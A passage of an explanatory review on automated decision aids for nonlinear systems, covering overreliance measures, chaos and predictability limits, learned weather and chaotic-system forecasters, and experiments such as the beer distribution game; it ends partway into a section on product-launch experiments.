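# Automated decision support for complex nonlinear systems and the risk of overreliance

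## Nonlinear systems, decision aids and how reliance is measured

Automated decision support is the use of computer systems to inform, warn or advise people who still formally make the decision. Examples include storm forecasts, prescribing alerts and stock-control software. These aids are most promising for systems that people judge poorly unaided, such as epidemics, supply chains, power grids and the weather, where effects arrive late, alter their own causes, or jump once some quantity crosses a limit. A good model often outperforms a person in these systems, but it still makes mistakes, and its users may follow it when it does. Researchers call this overreliance, and how common it appears depends a good deal on how they measure it.

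### A reservoir with a late inflow

A system is nonlinear when its response is not proportional to its cause, so adding the separate effects of two changes does not give their combined effect. A familiar example is a reservoir that should hold 100 million cubic metres but holds 80. The river brings in as much as the town draws, so the level stays constant. The operator can order extra water from a dam upstream, but it takes four days to arrive.

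The volume in the reservoir is a stock, and the inflow and outflow are flows. Only the difference between the flows changes the stock, so the reservoir can keep rising while its inflow falls. If the operator follows a sensible-looking rule of ordering a quarter of the shortfall each morning, the level determines the order and the order later changes the level, creating a delayed feedback loop.

On each of the first four mornings, the gauge reads 80 and the operator orders 5 million. These orders add up to the whole 20 million, but none of it has arrived. On the fifth morning the gauge reads 85, so the operator orders another 3.75 million. The level reaches 100 on the eighth morning with 7.5 million still on its way, and it peaks at 107.5. The operator's mistake was to base each order on the gauge alone and forget the water already in the channel.

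Strictly speaking, everything up to this point is linear. Double the shortfall and the overshoot doubles too. What breaks the proportion is a threshold, a level at which the system starts to behave differently. Put the crest of a spillway at 105, and assume that whatever rises above it runs off at once. A shortfall of 10 million then leads to no spill at all, a shortfall of 20 spills 2.5 million, and a shortfall of 40 spills 10 million. (Real spillways are nonlinear in a further way: the flow grows roughly with the depth of water over the crest to the power 1.5, so twice the depth gives about 2.8 times the flow.)

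An operator who had only corrected small shortfalls would have no record of a spill and no reason from experience to expect one. A statistical model fitted to data from the same years would have the same gap. A shortfall of 40 would be out of distribution for the model, meaning unlike the cases used to build it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable medical system may meet an unfamiliar input and still make a confident, wrong prediction, which a busy clinician has little reason to question.

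None of this makes the reservoir chaotic. A chaotic system magnifies tiny differences in its starting state exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast it. This can happen even in a system that has only three variables and follows fixed rules. A complicated system such as a mechanical watch can have hundreds of parts and still keep small errors small.

### What a decision aid takes over

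*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the reservoir, the four stages are reading the gauges, forecasting the inflow, recommending a release, and moving the gate with a motor. A decision aid covers some or all of the first three stages.

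A weather model mainly automates analysis. It turns data from stations and satellites into a forecast, or into an ensemble forecast, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or models. The spread of the set indicates how uncertain the outlook is. A person still decides whether to open the gates. An alarm performs a much cruder analysis. It compares a reading with a limit and shows only on or off, so its user cannot tell whether a reading is just within the limit or well within it. A cockpit warning that instructs the pilot to climb goes beyond analysis and selects an action. A route planner gathers traffic data, predicts travel times and proposes a road, but the driver still steers.

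A language model has no fixed place on this scale. It gathers and analyses information when a user asks it to condense a week of gauge readings, and it chooses an action when the user asks which gate to open. If someone has connected it to the gate controls, it can also carry out that action. All of this can happen in one conversation, and the user may not notice when a summary becomes a recommendation.

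The stage of automation matters because it determines which mistakes the person can still make. A user who receives a forecast can misread it or weigh it badly, but must still think about what to do. When the system recommends an action, the easiest course is to accept it. Once the machine acts by itself, the person's remaining job is to watch and step in. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it.

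### Errors of following and errors of neglect

Overreliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The older literature on automation calls them misuse and disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Underreliance gets less attention but is also harmful. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, cite paper mills in which some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

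Automation bias is narrower than overreliance. Mosier and colleagues define it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring). It leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

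Prescribing software provides an example of each. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without software, apparently because they took the absence of an alert to mean that there was no error. They also acted on false alerts. Definitions vary, though. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, counts failure to act on an accurate signal as an omission error, whereas the definitions used here would class it as underreliance. Error counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare without checking how each study defines its errors.

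The same work gives three conditions for complacency: a person monitors an automated system, the person checks it less often than some proper rate, and performance fails as a result. The proper rate is hard to set because checking takes time, and if an aid fails once in ten thousand hours, infrequent checks may be reasonable. Many researchers have avoided this problem by counting the failures that people miss or notice slowly, but someone who monitors carefully can also miss a failure.

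*Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, recorded checking directly by logging time spent, clicks and pages opened. Even these measures can disagree. Participants told about system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on the second level of the system's information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group, but clicked more often there (33 times compared with 28). The groups were small and individuals varied widely within them, so these differences are weak evidence, but they suggest that no single logged measure is a good proxy for vigilance.

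### Trust and reliance

People who trust an aid often follow it, but Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the aid influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on the aid, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust the controller but use it because the workload leaves no alternative.

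Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by what people do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that researchers cannot tell from ratings of trust and confidence whether people rely on an aid appropriately. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. Their confidence rose with the system, even in cases where they had replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one, so a survey of how they felt would have made the system look successful in those cases.

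Lee and See add two terms that are useful for systems with thresholds. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do, and it has good resolution when it rises and falls with the aid's capability. For example, an inflow forecast may be reliable in ordinary weeks and poor in floods. A user who trusts it to the same moderate degree all year may be well calibrated on average but have no resolution, and will rely on it too much in the flood weeks, which matter most.

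### One hundred cases

Raees and Papangelis adopt Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. In a hypothetical example, a person makes 100 choices between two options with the help of an aid that is right in 80 of them.

| | User follows the aid | User rejects the aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 76 (right answer) | 4 (wrong answer) | 80 |
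| Aid wrong | 12 (wrong answer) | 8 (right answer) | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the underreliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The user ends up right in 76 + 8 = 84 cases, compared with 80 for the aid alone. So a person can follow most of an aid's bad advice and still be right more often than the aid. Whether the aid improves the person's score depends on how well they would do alone. Someone who scores 72% unaided gains 12 percentage points, while someone who scores 90% loses 6.

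The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the aid, is 88%. By itself, this rate is almost uninformative, because users with the same rate can differ widely in accuracy. A user who followed 80 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones would also agree 88% of the time, with a final accuracy of 92%. A user who followed 68 right recommendations and all 20 wrong ones would have the same agreement rate but a final accuracy of only 68%.

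If $p$ is the aid's accuracy, $o$ the overreliance rate and $u$ the underreliance rate, then final accuracy is

$$A = p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o).$$

With more than two options the second term is too high, since a person can reject a wrong answer and then pick another wrong one. The formula can also be used to estimate the net effect of a remedy. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, a redesign that cut overreliance from 60% to 40% would save 4 cases in every 100. If it also made users warier of good advice, so that underreliance rose from 5% to 10%, it would lose 4 cases, cancelling the gain. This trade-off gets worse as the aid gets more accurate, provided all errors are equally harmful. In reservoir management, though, a missed flood is far worse than an unnecessary release.

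A deeper problem with the 60% is that the aid may not have caused all 12 wrong answers. To check, researchers ask people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did in some form. Suppose the user's first answers were right in 72 cases: 60 of the 80 in which the aid was right, and 12 of the 20 in which it was wrong. Then in 8 of the 12 cases of overreliance, the user had already made the same mistake as the aid, and in only 4 did the user give up a right answer for a wrong one.

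*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sets out measures that use only the cases where the user and the aid initially disagreed, 32 in this example. The user switched to the aid's answer in 20 of them, a switch fraction of 62.5%. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user switched, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user kept the first answer, here 8 of 12, or 67%. These results are much less alarming than the original 60%, although they come from the same final decisions.

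The two-step procedure may understate automation bias in ordinary use because it makes people form their own answer before they see the advice. An alarm or a route planner rarely gives its users that chance, and part of the harm comes from users not bothering to form one.

### When there is no answer key

Forecasts are usually quantities, so classifying them as "followed" or "rejected" is too coarse. Researchers instead use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate. An operator who expects an inflow of 40, sees a forecast of 60 and settles on 55 has given the forecast a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. Whether 0.75 is too much depends on the past accuracy of both the operator and the model.

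All of these measures are harder to apply to language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts the advice, that an answer can be partly right, and that a user may accept the model's argument but reject its recommendation. They suggest tracking how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft, how its influence builds up from turn to turn, and whether users open the sources. They also propose defining overreliance by outcomes, as cases where a person relied on the model and did not achieve the result they wanted.

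Judging reliance by outcomes seems reasonable for open-ended tasks but is risky for the systems at issue here. If operators lower a reservoir whenever a sound forecast gives a 70% chance of flooding, they will release water unnecessarily about three times in ten, and an outcome measure would record each of those releases as overreliance. Delays make it harder to connect a result with the decision behind it. In a feedback loop, the decision also changes what happens next, so an operator who follows the advice never sees what would have happened if they had rejected it. A fair measure of reliance on forecasts needs many comparable cases and a record of what the user could have known at the time, and both are hard to obtain for rare events.

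## What mathematics says about predicting nonlinear systems

How much a user should rely on a forecast depends partly on how far ahead a correct forecast is possible. Mathematicians can estimate this roughly for chaotic systems. Some limits come from the system itself and apply to every forecaster, human or machine. Others come from coarse measurements, slow calculation or a poor model, and a machine can extend those limits, though often by less than one would expect.

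### Two nearly equal starts

The logistic map is a one-line rule that biologists have used as a crude model of a population:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

The population $x$ lies between 0 and 1. It grows while it is small and crashes when it gets crowded. From a start of 0.300, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the second gives 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376. The table shows the populations from this start and from a second one that differs by one thousandth.

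| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |
| 9 | 0.9890 | 0.8081 | 0.1809 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.5768 |

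The initial difference has little effect up to step 4, but by step 10 one population has almost died out and the other is above 0.6.

The gap does not grow smoothly, and at step 3 it even shrinks. What happens to a small gap depends on the slope of the rule at the current value, which is 4 − 8x. Near 0.54 the slope is about −0.3, so the gap falls to less than a third of its size. Near 0.02 the slope is about 3.8, so the gap almost quadruples. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, averages these effects over a long run:

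$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\ln|4-8x_i|$$

For this map, λ equals ln 2 (about 0.69) from almost every start, so a small error doubles per step on average. A change of variable makes the doubling exact. If $x = \sin^2(\pi y)$, each step doubles $y$ and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step uses up one digit of what the forecaster knew about the start. A forecaster who knew twenty binary digits has no basis for a forecast after twenty steps.

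### The predictability horizon

A small initial error $\delta$ grows roughly as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, $\Delta$, and solving for the time gives the predictability horizon:

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 6.6 steps, and in the table the gap passes 0.1 at step 7. An initial error of one millionth gives about 17 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 more steps, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision.

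Skill cannot change λ, which is a property of the system. Better instruments reduce δ, and a user with a less demanding purpose can accept a larger Δ. A machine can combine many measurements and apply the rule accurately thousands of times, whereas a person who extended the latest trend in the table would go wrong at step 2. The formula slightly overestimates how far ahead we can predict, because it assumes a perfect model, and a real one adds new error at every step.

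### Lorenz and the weather

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, discovered this kind of error growth by accident. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) recounts how he tried to repeat part of a run of a simplified weather model with 12 variables. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed only three decimal places although the computer worked with more. About an hour later, the computer had simulated some two months of weather, and the new results looked nothing like the old. The differences had doubled about every four simulated days. At that rate, an error doubles ten times in 40 days and grows roughly a thousandfold, which is enough to carry it from the third decimal place to the leading digits.

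Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in a system of only three equations. He also gave an argument that applies to any forecasting method, whether it uses an experienced forecaster, a set of equations or a neural network. Suppose the atmosphere returns to a state that observers cannot distinguish from an earlier one, and the weather then develops differently. Any method that works from those observations must make the same forecast both times, so it must be wrong at least once. The argument does not establish how soon the forecast fails, and Lorenz allowed that for the atmosphere it could be a few days or a few centuries.

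In the logistic map, a better measurement always buys some extra time. A paper that Lorenz published in 1969 suggested that the atmosphere is less forgiving, because it contains motions of many sizes and errors in the small ones grow faster. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast cyclones seven days ahead. Imagine that its observations are perfect, so that the size of the boxes is the only source of error. Halving the boxes brings in smaller motions whose errors grow twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

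$$7\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right)=14 \text{ days}$$

Even an infinitely powerful computer would only double the original forecast range. In Lorenz's 1969 calculation, motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, those the size of a cyclone for a few days, and the largest for a few weeks. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) use the title phrase for this fixed limit to distinguish it from the ordinary sensitivity to initial conditions in the three-equation model.

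Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow have such a barrier, and the 14 days follow from the numbers assumed in the illustration. But simulations point to a similar figure. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in physics-based weather models, tiny disturbances begin in areas of convection and affect even the largest planetary patterns after about two weeks.

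### From one forecast to many

A forecaster who cannot predict what will happen may still be able to say how likely each outcome is. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the logistic population starts between 0.299 and 0.301, and uses a computer to run the rule from many starting values spread evenly over that range. A single number is an adequate forecast at step 4, when every run lies between 0.018 and 0.028, but would be misleading at step 8, when the runs range from 0.19 to 0.72.

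The set of runs as a whole is still informative. If the population does damage only above 0.9, the user can ignore the danger at step 8, because no run comes near that level. At step 9, about 58% of the runs exceed it. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent damage of 4, it is worth taking whenever the probability of damage is above 25%, so the user should take it at step 9. By step 12 the share is about 22%, close to the 20% of the time that the population spends above 0.9 in the long run, so knowing the starting value adds almost nothing to the forecast.

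Weather centres do the same with an ensemble, typically of about 50 forecasts. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, measures the uncertainty as the root-mean-square distance of the ensemble's members from their mean. This spread differs from day to day because some states of the atmosphere are more predictable than others. When it is narrow, users can rely on forecasts further ahead than usual. Palmer reports that relief agencies, which once waited for a disaster, now fix a threshold probability in advance and send supplies when the forecast exceeds it. These uses depend on the ensemble covering the real uncertainty. If its starting states are too alike, its spread will be narrow even when the outlook is very uncertain, and people who rely on it will be too confident.

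The 20% in the example also shows why averages can remain predictable after individual paths no longer are. Every start leads to the same long-run share, so an initial error does not affect it. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) distinguishes two questions about climate, neither of which requires knowing the weather on a particular day. One is, for example, whether the next winter will be colder than normal. Sea-surface temperatures change slowly and affect the weather above them, so they may provide some information about this well beyond the range of daily forecasts. The other is how weather statistics would change if conditions changed, for example if the carbon dioxide concentration doubled.

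### Models that learn chaos from data

A forecaster can predict a system without knowing its governing equations. Lorenz noticed that in his three-equation system each peak of one variable almost determined the height of the next, and he remarked that an investigator could build an empirical forecasting scheme from a plot of successive peaks. Learned models apply the same idea to far more data.

An influential early example is reservoir computing, which Pathak, Hunt and colleagues applied in 2018 to systems that are chaotic in space as well as time. The reservoir is a large network with fixed, usually random, connections. Incoming data change its state, which retains traces of recent inputs. Researchers train only the output layer, using linear regression to predict the next value in the data, so training takes little computation. They then feed each prediction back in as the next input.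 Errors carry over from one prediction to the next, and the horizon formula applies as it does to any other method. *Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal chaos* (2025) refines the technique by combining parallel reservoirs with a method for reducing the number of variables.

A trained reservoir normally forecasts only the system it was trained on. Newer pretrained models are meant to forecast unfamiliar systems with a single network, using a short stretch of observations from each. *Panda* (2025) introduced a model of this kind, trained on a large collection of artificial chaotic systems. *ChaosNexus* (2025) introduced another and tested it on weather data. Without any training on that dataset, the model forecast better than baseline models trained on up to 473,000 samples from it. Models pretrained on chaotic systems also did better than models pretrained on larger collections of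 general time series.

Such results are less impressive if the baselines are weak. *Context parroting* (2025) tests a very simple baseline, which searches the data given to the model for an earlier stretch that resembles the latest one and copies what came next. On chaotic systems, this method outperformed the pretrained models in the comparison. One of them, Chronos, did well on Lorenz's three equations because it behaved much like the copying method, whereas the others underestimated the swings and often settled towards the average. A flat forecast can keep the average error fairly low, but it is useless to someone who needs warning of an extreme.

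Forecasts are still accurate only over short periods. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026), the Panda model forecast a simulated food chain accurately for several cycles, but then its predictions diverged from the simulation. Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, had limited accuracy even at short range.

### Small errors in learned weather models

Learned weather models train on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather, and their forecasts rival those of physics-based models on standard scores. But researchers disagree about whether small errors grow in learned models as they do in the atmosphere.

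Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started pairs of forecasts from slightly different states in a physics-based model and in Pangu-Weather, a learned one. With differences as large as today's measurement errors, the two models behaved similarly. When the researchers divided the differences by 1,000, they grew very quickly at first in the physics-based model, as theory predicts, but slowly in Pangu-Weather. Palmer finds this unsurprising because the small-scale errors in real data are already about as large as they can get, so a network has no examples of tiny ones growing. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, then tested several more learned models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but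 it came from numerical noise.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models are accurate for the same reason that they lack rapid error growth. Training data leave out the fastest and smallest motions, so the network learns their average effect on the large ones without the errors they generate. The team tested this by training 12 networks of identical design on data from an artificial system, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, and varying the amount of detail in the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but lacked the rapid error growth. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

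The four published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no rapid growth of small errors. The one-hour version came much closer to the error growth in a physics-based model but was skilful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may occur because a one-hour model takes 24 steps a day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. This build-up is a less convincing explanation of the error growth, because in the artificial system, networks trained only on the slow variables mostly failed to develop rapid error growth even at the shortest interval. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour version has the real butterfly effect.

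Newer models that generate ensembles do somewhat better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares 50-member ensembles from four of them with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the spread in the learned ensembles matched that of the physics-based ensemble after about 12 hours. In all four, errors also moved from smaller to larger scales, as they should. The results at about 400 km are harder to interpret because three of the models began with errors already near their maximum, which left little growth to observe. NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of learned and physical components, began with much smaller errors, but they failed to grow. The comparison also covers only one starting date, in June 2021.

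The defect may not matter much yet for everyday forecasts. Eos (2023), the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that measurement errors were still large enough to make the butterfly effect comparatively negligible. But the defect would matter to someone who used a learned model to decide whether better observations were worth buying. The first group of models that Selz and Craig tested in 2026 showed no sign of a fundamental limit to predictability, so such a model could overstate how much forecasts would improve with better observations.

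### When the rule changes or people react

The calculations so far assume that the rule stays the same. If the 4 in the logistic map drifts up to 4.1, most steps change little. But a population of 0.5 now goes to 1.025, then to −0.105, and keeps falling. In a real population this would mean extinction. For a model fitted to years when the factor was 4, a collapse is out of distribution, and neither more data from those years nor a faster computer would help. Someone who knows the rule can at least work out what happens at 4.1, if they suspect the factor is drifting.

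*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* reports that the pretrained models Panda and Chronos-2 had this problem with the simulated food chain, and neither predicted its collapse. Physics-based models can have the same problem because they also contain fitted formulas. Lorenz warned in 1975 that all standard weather observations come from a period between ice ages, so a formula that fits them well may fail under glacial conditions. He also described systems that keep one set of statistics for a long time and then switch to another without any outside cause. In those systems, even past averages are unreliable for predicting future ones.

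A different problem arises when people respond to the forecast. Suppose an epidemic would cause 1,000 cases if nobody changed their behaviour, but people reduce their contacts in proportion to the number of cases forecast, $f$, so the actual number is $1000 - 0.5f$. A forecast of 1,000 then produces 500 cases. The only forecast that comes true is 667, and to find it the health agency must know how strongly people will react. The strength of the reaction depends on how many people rely on the forecast, which may change after each success or failure.

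If people respond only to forecasts above a certain threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose people ignore any forecast below 500 cases, which leads to 1,000 cases, but stay at home if the forecast is 500 or more, which leads to 200. Any single number the agency publishes will then be wrong. It can still forecast that there will be 1,000 cases if people carry on as usual and 200 if they stay at home. But anyone who later compares only the published 1,000 with the 200 that occurred will conclude that the forecast was badly wrong, even though the warning prevented 800 cases.

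## Experiments on people controlling simulated systems without help

People who manage a reservoir, an epidemic or a factory must act on a system as well as forecast it. Their performance is hard to judge because nobody can go back and try different decisions. Researchers have therefore put people in charge of simulated systems, where a computer can replay the same events under another policy. In most of these experiments people did far worse than a simple rule, even when they knew how the system worked. Researchers disagree about why, and about how much practice helps.

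### The beer distribution game

The best-known simulation is the beer distribution game, a board game from MIT about a supply chain. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. One person plays each role and decides every week how much to order. Beer takes about three weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of unfilled orders costs $1. The four players try to keep the team's total cost low, but they are not allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much customers order.

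*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; journal version 1989) analysed games played by students and executives. Each game starts in balance, with 12 cases of beer in every stock and four cases a week moving down the supply chain. In week 5 customer demand rises to eight cases a week and stays there. Nothing else disturbs the system, yet orders and stocks swing up and down with an average period of 21 weeks. The retailer's stock runs down first, followed by the others in turn. Players respond to the shortage by ordering more than their own customers ask for, so the swings grow larger up the chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. When the beer finally arrives, stocks overshoot and orders collapse.

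| Role | Peak weekly order (cases) | Largest backlog (cases) | Peak stock (cases) | Mean cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | 25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. The game is too complex for anyone to calculate the best possible play, so Sterman set the benchmark by taking a simple ordering rule and searching by computer for the settings that gave the lowest cost. The rule used only information that a player would have had, but he tuned it to this game's demand, which no player knew in advance. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the players. His sample, however, is biased in their favor. He kept only 11 of 48 games, discarding the rest because of errors in the players'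 handwritten records, and the worst games were slightly more likely to contain errors.

To find out where the players went wrong, Sterman fitted the same rule to each player's orders. In slightly simplified form it is

$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\big[(S^*-S)+\beta(L^*-L)\big],$$

with a minimum of zero. Here $S$ is the stock, $L$ is the supply line (beer ordered but not yet received), and the starred letters are the player's targets for them. The number α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β measures how far the player takes the supply line into account.

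Suppose a player expects demand of 8 cases a week, has 2 in stock and wants 12. With a three-week delivery delay, a steady flow of 8 cases a week requires 24 on order. The player already has 34 on order, and the extra 10 will fill the gap in the stock. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, the player orders the correct 8 cases. With β at 0, the player ignores the cases on order, orders 13, and keeps ordering too much each week until the first delivery arrives. The reservoir operator who ordered a quarter of the shortfall each morning and forgot the water in the channel had an α of 0.25 and a β of 0.

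The fitted rule explained 71% of the variation in orders for the average player. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of their supply line. One factory manager with a β of 0 ordered up to 50 cases a week during a shortage and later had 69 in stock. Another, with a β of about 1, faced an even larger surge in orders but damped it, cutting back before the backlog peaked because enough beer was already on its way.

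After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell steeply, and some did not believe the real figures. Many thought they needed better demand forecasts, but a player who ignores the supply line would order too much even with a perfect forecast. Sterman calls such errors "misperceptions of feedback", in which people overlook delays and blame outside events for swings that their own decisions cause.

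A player may have a low β for reasons other than forgetting the beer on order. Someone who expects the supplier to run out has a reason to order extra, and players who know nothing about future demand may be cautious. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed some of these reasons by telling all the players how likely each level of demand was and eliminating the usual operational causes of the bullwhip effect. The effect still appeared, although each player continued to depend on three other people whose orders they could not predict.

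It is also unclear how far the result applies to firms. Production of materials in the United States fluctuated more than production of consumer goods between 1947 and 1987, as one would expect from the game. But Sterman thought it implausible that managers forget what they have on order. He suggested that in real markets the supply line is spread over many competitors, none of whom can see all of it. A property developer, for example, may not know how many rivals have begun to build. Nobody then has the information to count the whole supply line, which is a different problem from the one in the game.

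### One player with complete information

*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) reports another experiment, this time without other players or missing information. Each of 49 people managed the simulated industry that makes an economy's machines. The participants included students with training in economics or control theory, professional economists and several company presidents. Every two simulated years, they chose how many machines to order for their own industry. The screen showed all the variables, including orders not yet delivered, and they had no time limit.

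The game is difficult because this industry needs machines to make machines. Ordering more capacity adds to the demand on existing capacity, so it worsens a shortage in the short run. The game starts in balance, with other industries ordering 450 units per period. In the third period, their orders rise to 500 per period and stay there.

The score is the average gap between the production customers want and the industry's capacity, so lower is better. The best possible score was 19, with balance restored in five periods. The mean score was 591, or 432 without one extreme case, and the best player scored 78. In a typical game, the player saw demand rise and ordered heavily, which raised demand further and led to even larger orders. Capacity grew to more than three times what the industry needed and then took 24 years to wear away. Only four players restored balance by the end of the game.

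Many players then started a second cycle. One waited decades for excess capacity to wear out and, when it was nearly gone, ordered 60 units to replace machines about to be scrapped. The order raised total demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, causing another shortage.

The only relevant information the players lacked was that the rise in demand was permanent. The optimal score assumes an immediate and well-judged response, so a cautious player would have missed it without making a reasoning error. But the missing information does not explain why cycles continued long after demand from other industries had settled. In 27 of the 49 games, there was no reliable sign in the fitted rule that the player took the supply line into account.

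Sterman also ran the players' average rule in a version of the simulation in which their orders did not affect demand, and it restored balance quickly and without swings. The rule was therefore reasonable for a small firm, whose orders hardly affect the market, but unsuitable for a whole industry. For about a fifth of the players, the fitted rule produced chaos when a computer ran it in the full simulation. A person in such a system may make it less predictable.

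Each player tried the task only once, so the experiment measures how people cope with a system that is new to them. It cannot show whether they would have learned to manage it.

### A town and a forest fire

Each of Sterman's tasks involves one kind of decision and one measure of success. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner had earlier studied a task more like governing. In his best-known experiment, 48 people each acted as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated small town, for ten simulated years. They could change taxes, housing, jobs and the policy of the town's watch factory, and the simulation linked about 2,000 variables. Some did well and others ruined the town. The successful mayors made more decisions, pursued several aims at once and tested their assumptions. The weaker ones jumped from one problem to the next or retreated to a single one they could manage. Sterman summarises Dörner's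 work as showing that people tend to think in single chains of cause and effect, so they have trouble when an action has side effects.

Lohhausen shows what people do when nobody tells them which problem matters. But good and bad mayors differ in so many ways that researchers cannot show that any single habit made the difference. The town also has no known best policy, so researchers can rank the mayors but cannot measure how far the best of them fell short.

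Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, used a narrower task in which he could change one feature at a time. Participants acted as fire chiefs and sent units to forest fires that kept spreading while they decided what to do. In some versions, the units' reports arrived late, which made results much worse. Participants could have compensated by letting the units make more decisions themselves, but they generally did not. Because the groups differed only in the delay, this design gives better evidence of what caused the poor results.

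Most of Brehmer's participants had never fought a fire, and Dörner's had never run a town, so their failures may reflect inexperience more than human judgement in general. Paich and Sterman (1992) made this criticism of much of the earlier work in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* and designed an experiment to address it.

### Five attempts at launching a product

In one experiment, 122 students, most of them at MIT's business school, each managed the launch of a new product against a computer-run competitor, a task that suited their training. They set the product's price and target capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. Sales grow exponentially at first because buyers recruit more buyers by word of mouth. Once almost everyone who wants the product has it, sales fall to replacement purchases. New capacity takes about a year to build, so a firm that keeps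 expanding while sales grow is likely to have too much capacity when they fall.

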